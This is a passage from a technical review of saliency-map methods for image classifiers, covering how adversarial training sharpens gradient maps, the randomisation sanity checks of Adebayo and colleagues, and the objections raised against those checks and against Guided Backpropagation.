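The middle regime is named after the Bayes-optimal classifier, whose gradient has no off-manifold part, according to the paper's argument. With little or no robust training, the networks responded more to random changes off the manifold than to changes along it. As the training became stronger, this reversed, and the gradients became more similar to the diffusion model's picture. Beyond a certain strength, the networks also responded less to changes along the manifold, and both accuracy and similarity declined. All the training methods produced this sequence. On ImageNet, similarity also rose with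 robustness, and with 64 × 64 images it fell again when the training was too strong.

The researchers say that off-manifold robustness correlates well with clear gradients, but they support this with curves and give no correlation coefficient. The curves also can't isolate what makes the gradients clearer, because stronger robust training changes much else about a network. The main CIFAR-10 comparison uses the gradient of the sum of all ten logits, not of a single class's logit. The researchers repeated it with only the predicted class and found no qualitative difference.

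Another experiment concerns how diffuse the maps are more than how noisy they are. The researchers used a variant of BlockMNIST with a fixed letter A in place of the pattern, and added noise to either the letter or the digit. An ordinary ResNet-18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust ResNet-18. This agrees with a finding by Shah and colleagues that robust networks' gradients highlight the informative regions.

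### Faint evidence or leftover sensitivity

Robust training makes gradient maps clearer, but we can't conclude from this whether the apparent noise in an ordinary network's map reflects patterns the network uses. Ordinary networks might rely on patterns too faint for people to see, or they might respond to irrelevant changes because nothing in training discouraged it.

Tsipras and colleagues give an example in which the faint patterns are real evidence. Each image belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong pixel equals the class in 95% of images and its opposite in the rest. Each of d other pixels has a mean of η times the class and a standard deviation of 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single faint pixel matches the class in only 51.2% of images. But averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, a third of η, so the sign of the average matches the class in 99.9%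 of images.

In the saliency map of a classifier that uses this average, 10,000 pixels are equally bright and the strong pixel is black. If the faint pattern varied in strength from pixel to pixel, the best weights would vary too, and the map would be a speckled but accurate picture of the evidence.

Changing each faint pixel by 0.06, a small fraction of its normal variation, reverses the average and lowers the classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong pixel keeps its 95% accuracy under any change smaller than 1, and its map has a single bright spot. Tsipras's team prove that any classifier with more than 99% accuracy on unaltered images in this example has at most 19% accuracy under attack. Robust training makes the map clearer here, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images because the network stops using real evidence.

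The pixels u and v illustrate the other possibility. Replacing 5u − v with 2u + 2v makes the map clearer without losing any evidence, because the difference between the pixels never contained any. The ordinary map is still faithful in the sense that the network would respond if someone made u and v differ. But they never differ in photographs, so the speckle plays no part in how the network classifies them.

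Accuracy should therefore help to separate the two readings. In Lunk's experiments, small attack limits made gradients sparser while accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. In Srinivas's experiments, the maps became clearer before accuracy fell steeply. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly for handwritten digits. These results suggest that at least some of the speckle is leftover sensitivity. Larger limits usually lower accuracy, as we'd expect if the network had to stop using faint evidence.

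But a loss of accuracy doesn't prove that the network had used such evidence. Robust training may also shrink weights that only cancel a distractor, such as the sunlight in the earlier toy model, which would also lower accuracy. Training on attacked images is also a harder task, and a network of fixed size may do worse for that reason alone.

Tsipras's team found direct evidence of weak features in a linear classifier trained to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that correlated weakly with the class, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. When the team trained ordinary classifiers on more and more of the weakly correlated pixels, accuracy rose and robustness fell, so those pixels contained usable evidence. They add that when training images are limited, some fragile features could also come from chance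 patterns in the data.

The off-manifold measurements can't settle whether the off-manifold part of a deep network's gradient is irrelevant. An autoencoder that compresses each image to 128 numbers will keep the main shapes and colours but lose faint texture. The experiment then counts that texture as off-manifold, even though real photographs contain it and it may help predict the class. One could test this by subtracting the autoencoder's reconstruction from every image and training a new classifier on what is left. If the classifier did much better than chance, some of the directions that robust networks stop responding to would contain evidence about the class. This wouldn't show that the original network used that evidence, but it would mean that the whole off-manifold gradient couldn't be dismissed as irrelevant.

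Both readings may be partly right for the same network. A standard network's saliency map for an owl image could contain leftover sensitivity that mild robust training would remove without reducing accuracy, as well as faint evidence from feathers or leaves that only stronger robust training would remove.

### What the clearer map costs

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* measured the drawbacks of adversarial training on three datasets. The table compares it with ordinary training. The Gini index measures how unequally brightness is distributed across a map, from 0 when it is uniform to nearly 1 when a single pixel has all of it. Output-side instability measures how much the map changes relative to changes in the logits, and lower values are better.

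| Dataset | Accuracy | Gini index of the gradient map | Output-side instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% → 79.9% | 0.54 → 0.74 | 11.03 → 13.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% → 80.5% | 0.49 → 0.68 | 2.33 → 2.55 |
| Imagenette | 96.3% → 70.8% | 0.51 → 0.53 | 2.74 → 2.88 |

The trade-off was worst on Imagenette, where the network lost 25.5 points of accuracy for a barely sparser map. The attack limit there was only one brightness step (1/255), compared with about 25 steps (0.1) on the other two datasets, so even a small limit can come with a large loss of accuracy.

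As in Bansal's experiments, adversarial training made the maps more stable when the researchers added noise to the image. The output-side result seems to contradict this, but the calculation may partly explain it. The researchers searched nearby images with the same predicted class for the largest ratio of the relative change in the map to the change in the logits. Robust training keeps the logits steady, which makes the denominator smaller. For example, the ratio is 1 if an ordinary network's map changes by 50% and its logits by 0.5, but 2 if a robust network's steadier map changes by 20% and its logits by 0.1. Dividing by the original derivatives also penalises sparse maps, because a change from 0.0001 to 0.0002 counts as 100%.

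The researchers reduced this instability by blurring the activations after an early layer during adversarial training and in the finished network. The map stayed about as sparse, and accuracy changed little except on Imagenette, where it fell further, to 66.6%.

They also tested the maps' pixel rankings by removing the highest-ranked pixels and measuring the drop in performance. For the plain gradient, adversarial training changed the score from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, and left it at 0.13 on Imagenette (higher is better). The robust networks' maps were therefore sparser but hardly better at identifying the pixels their own networks relied on.

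People nevertheless preferred them. Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision saw maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images without being told which network each map came from. They rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the map made them trust the classification. The average was 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 for adversarially trained ones and 3.14 for those with blurred activations. The students placed more trust in networks that were about ten points less accurate on ordinary images. A clear map may therefore lead people to trust a classifier more than they should, unless resistance to attacks matters more than ordinary accuracy.

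### A robust network's map explains the robust network

A robust network's map may not show why an ordinary network of the same design recognised an owl, because the two have different weights and may use different evidence. In Tsipras's example, both classifiers usually give the right answer, but the ordinary one responds only to the 10,000 faint pixels and the robust one only to the strong pixel, so their maps have no bright pixel in common.

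Smoothing the ordinary network's map can hide such differences. Bansal and colleagues compared maps from their ordinary ResNet-50 with raw gradient maps from the robust version. As SmoothGrad averaged over a larger number of noisy copies, the similarity rose to as much as 1.4 times its original value. Guided Backpropagation raised the similarity from 0.239 to 0.377. They warn that people may misread maps that make two different classifiers look alike.

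The greater similarity might arise partly because both networks respond to the same broad features, which speckle had obscured in the ordinary network's map. But two smooth pictures derived from the same photograph may also look alike regardless of what the networks respond to.

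## The random-weights test: clear maps that ignore the network

Guided Backpropagation produces a crisp outline of the owl from an ordinary network's backward pass, without retraining the network or averaging over noisy copies of the image. The outline looks much more like an owl than the raw gradient map does. But it can stay almost the same when researchers replace many of the network's weights with random numbers, so it is unclear what the outline explains.

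### A second condition at every ReLU

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation to visualise what the higher layers of a network respond to. In an ordinary backward pass, a ReLU lets the gradient through if its forward input was positive. Guided Backpropagation also requires the arriving gradient to be positive. DeconvNet, an earlier method, checks only the arriving gradient. The table shows what each rule passes on for four units.

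| Unit | Forward input | Arriving gradient | Ordinary backward pass | DeconvNet | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unit 3 is active but counts against the score, so Guided Backpropagation blocks it. Springenberg and colleagues intended this, because they were looking for whatever raises a unit's activation. They also point out that the result is no longer a true gradient. Suppose one pixel feeds all four units with a weight of 1. Its derivative is 4 − 5 + 1 = 0, so a tiny change in the pixel doesn't affect the score, but Guided Backpropagation gives it a value of 5.

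In an ordinary backward pass, positive and negative contributions to a pixel's gradient largely cancel, and the remainder can differ sharply between neighbouring pixels. Guided Backpropagation drops the negative contributions at every layer, so the positive ones add up.

### How the photograph gets into the map

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) works out what the remaining contributions add up to. It starts with a network whose weights are all random, consisting of one convolution layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that produces the logits.

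Take a patch of two pixels with the values (3, 1), and eight filters that point in evenly spaced directions: (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7), (0, 1) and so on around the circle. Four of them give a positive result on this patch: (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7), (0, 1) and (0.7, −0.7). Their sum is (2.4, 1), which resembles the patch because a filter is active only if it points roughly the same way. With more filters, the ratio approaches 3 : 1. (A patch of (6, 2) would activate the same filters, so the sum recovers the pattern within a patch but not its overall brightness.)

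Now suppose every filter occurs twice, and the next layer gives one copy a weight of +1 and the other −1. In the gradient, the copies cancel and both pixels get zero. Guided Backpropagation blocks the copies with −1 and returns (2.4, 1). With random weights, the terms don't cancel exactly, so the gradient has a random remainder, while the guided map is still close to the patch. Nie and colleagues prove that with enough filters, the guided map approximates the image, whichever class is chosen, and the gradient map approximates random noise.

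They confirmed this with a photograph of a tabby cat and 256 random filters, each 7 × 7 pixels. The guided map showed the cat and the gradient map showed noise. The noisy map is a fair description of this network, since nothing in its weights is specific to cats. Small filters make the image easier to recover because each patch contains only 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 numbers. In a fully connected network, where every unit takes in the whole image, even 70,000 random units gave a poorer picture than 64 filters in the convolutional network.

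Training makes the recovery less complete. In a VGG-16 with random weights, the guided map reproduced every detail of the photograph, but in the trained VGG-16 much of the background was missing. Nie and colleagues explain that trained filters in the first layer mostly respond to edges, so patches without edges disappear from the map, and later convolution layers remove more of the image. The guided map therefore depends on the trained convolution layers.

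This map hardly depends on the layers that choose the class. It barely changed when Nie's team randomized the weights from the last convolution block onward, keeping the earlier trained weights. It also barely changed when they asked about another class, or slightly altered a photograph of a panda so that the network labelled it a busby (a tall fur hat). The last two changes greatly altered the gradient map. Sixt and colleagues attribute this kind of insensitivity to convergence. With many modified backward rules, the signal approaches the same map after enough layers, whatever class it started from. The true gradient doesn't converge in this way.

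### Replacing the weights from the top down

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a general test for attribution methods. The test computes a map from a trained network, replaces weights with random ones and computes the map again. If the map stays the same, it can't show what the network has learned.

They randomised the network's layers from the output down towards the pixels. In an Inception-v3 trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps, each randomising one more block of layers. They also randomised single layers while keeping the others, and repeated the tests on a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, trained on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST.

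They used four measures of similarity. Two are rank correlations, one of the signed values and one of the absolute values. The third, SSIM (the structural similarity index), compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. The fourth correlates the directions of the edges in the two maps. To check that a score of zero meant no similarity, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

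The gradient map and Grad-CAM's coarse heatmap both changed when the weights were randomised. The Guided Backpropagation map did not change on any of the networks, according to the paper. That may not hold in general, because Nie and colleagues found that randomising only the first layer of VGG-16 blurred its guided map.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on the measure. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But a person could still make out the bird in the photograph after several blocks had been randomized, and the other measures reflected this resemblance. Both methods multiply gradients by the image. In an image of a handwritten digit, most pixels are zero, so most of the map is zero whatever the weights are, and the digit remains visible even if random numbers replace the gradient.

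In a medical example from the same paper, an Inception-v4 had learned to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Its guided map was virtually indistinguishable from that of the same network with random weights, so a doctor could hardly have used the map to tell whether the network had learned anything.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Their gradient maps differed substantially from those of properly trained networks. The guided maps changed too, but they still covered most of the digit, so they would look plausible to someone who didn't know the labels had been shuffled.

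### A comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for three photographs and found that the maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants resembled it most. An edge map of an owl photograph contains the owl's outline, so a viewer who expects to see an owl may mistake the map for an explanation of the classifier's prediction.

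A true gradient can also look like an edge map. The researchers considered a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Each pixel lies under nine positions of the filter, and its derivative is the sum of the weights applied to it at the positions where the ReLU is active. In a uniform region, all nine ReLUs are in the same state, so every pixel has the same derivative. Near an edge, some are active and others aren't, so the derivatives change and the edge appears in the map. The map of the uniform sky in the random-patch section was uneven because different gradients arrived from the later layers, whereas each position here receives a gradient of 1.

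An edge-like map can also depend heavily on the trained weights. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) describes a method that searches for a set of pixels sufficient for the network. Randomising all the weights changed its edge-like maps considerably. Over 100 ImageNet photographs, the correlation between the maps before and after was 0.28, and the regions they selected shared only 4% of their combined area. You therefore can't tell whether a map depends on the network just by looking at it.

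### Objections to the test

In an earlier version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo's team reported that networks with random weights produced explanations similar to those of trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that the similarity came from ignoring signs and from counting pixels to which Integrated Gradients assigns zero because of its baseline. When they corrected for both, the trained and random networks' attributions were uncorrelated. The signed correlation in the later paper supports their reply. But people often look at maps of absolute values, which hide the signs, and Sundararajan and Taly acknowledge that how viewers interpret the difference needs more study.

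In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the test's result can depend on the images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map of the trained network highlights the digit. A random network's map may highlight it too, because the image contains nothing else. The two maps are then alike even if the method works properly.

To avoid this, they designed tasks in which they knew where the evidence was. In one, the images contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape, both to 99% accuracy. In another task, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, in random positions. The label depended only on the photograph from a fixed group of five classes, which included espresso. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy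 on this task.

By eye, the gradient map and the guided map both highlighted the part of the image that determined the label, and both differed from a random network's maps. Guided Backpropagation therefore passes the test on these tasks. This is compatible with Nie's analysis, because a network trained to ignore baboons can filter them out in its convolution layers, leaving only the espresso in the guided map. Zheng and colleagues similarly interpret such maps as showing which input information a network uses, rather than a score for each pixel. On this reading, a guided map can show that the network uses the espresso, but not whether a given pixel counts for or against the class.

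The espresso result is harder to reconcile with BlockMNIST, where the gradient also fell on the uninformative block because other images had a digit there. The espresso could also have been in either position. Leakage might be weaker when a recognisable object fills the other half, or it might be too faint to notice in a few example maps. Measuring each half's share of the gradient would help decide between these explanations.

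Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. For two windows with the same average brightness, SSIM is

(2 × covariance + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C),

where A and B are the two maps and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, maps with a covariance of 0.5 score 0.50, and maps of unrelated noise score 0.005. Since the test treats low similarity as good, a method that returned fresh random noise every time, without using the network or the photograph, would get a nearly perfect score. The noise in gradient maps may therefore account for part of their good result.

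Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to a smooth lake, randomising the layers above them can't make the network respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. In a ResNet-34, skip connections also carry the signal past a randomised layer, and Binder and colleagues found that the logits before and after randomisation were clearly correlated.

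Strongly active units also tend to remain influential when the weights above them are random. Suppose one group of units is five times as active as another of the same size. When the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's contribution exceeds it only about 6% of the time. A faithful map should therefore keep some similarity to the original map, and the raw gradient may lose this similarity because it is noisy.

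Binder's team also compared the methods on three trained networks without changing any weights. In each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the 30 regions each method ranked highest with blurred copies and measured how quickly the prediction weakened. It weakened substantially faster with Guided Backpropagation than with the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. This is evidence that the noisy map is not the better guide to important regions.

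Removing regions by blurring them may have favored maps that mark edges, though. Blurring hardly changes a patch of clear sky but destroys the detail in a patch full of edges, so these maps select the patches where blurring does the most damage. Running an edge detector through the same procedure would show how much this matters. The test also makes large changes to regions 8 or 15 pixels wide, whereas the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to single pixels.

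Binder and colleagues accept that changing a network's weights should affect its maps, but they recommend using the test only to check whether there is an effect. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still includes the test as an additional diagnostic while acknowledging these shortcomings. It reports that when the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomised, the gradient map's similarity to the original was between 0.19 and 0.42 on three measures. SplitLRP, another method in the comparison, kept a rank correlation of about 1.00. Sarpong and Commey still give Guided Backpropagation as their example of a method that fails the test because of its modified backward rule.

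### The owl's outline as a standard

Yona and Greenfeld's images of digits with added shapes also show why a person's outline of the main object can't serve as the correct map. A person might well outline the digit, which would be right for the network that names digits but wrong for the one that identifies the added shape, even though both receive the same image. Likewise, the subject of the photograph had no bearing on the label in Brocki and Chung's experiment with black squares.

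A classifier may recognize an owl photograph by the bird's outline, the texture of its feathers, the branch or the forest, because the task wasn't designed so that only one part of the image can matter. If the classifier relies on the forest, a map with bright trees and a dark owl is correct, and it shows the user that the classifier may miss an owl in a barn. A method that always outlines the owl would hide this problem.

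An outline may also fail to answer the user's question. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) argues that people rarely ask only why a network chose a class. They often want to know why it chose one class over another, such as husky over shih-tzu, or why it chose a broader category, such as dog. Fur texture may distinguish the two breeds without helping to tell a dog from a cat.

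In the earlier owl and hawk example, feathers raised both logits equally, so they would be bright in the gradient map of the owl logit but black in the map of the difference between the two logits. Both maps are correct, but they show gradients of different quantities for the same network and photograph. Elisha and colleagues therefore propose scoring comparative maps by removing the highlighted regions and tracking the gap between the two classes' probabilities.

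A map that looks wrong can be more faithful to the network than one that looks right. In the sunlit scene from the toy models, x1 is the owl pixel and x2 is the leaf pixel. One network could compute ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2), which cancels the sunlight, and another could compute ReLU(x1) alone. Guided Backpropagation blocks the −1 that arrives at the leaf's ReLU, so it gives both networks the same map, with a bright owl and a black leaf. In the gradient map, the leaf is as bright as the owl for the first network and black for the second, which shows that only the first network uses the leaf. With many leaf pixels and unequal weights, the first network's gradient map would be full of speckle.
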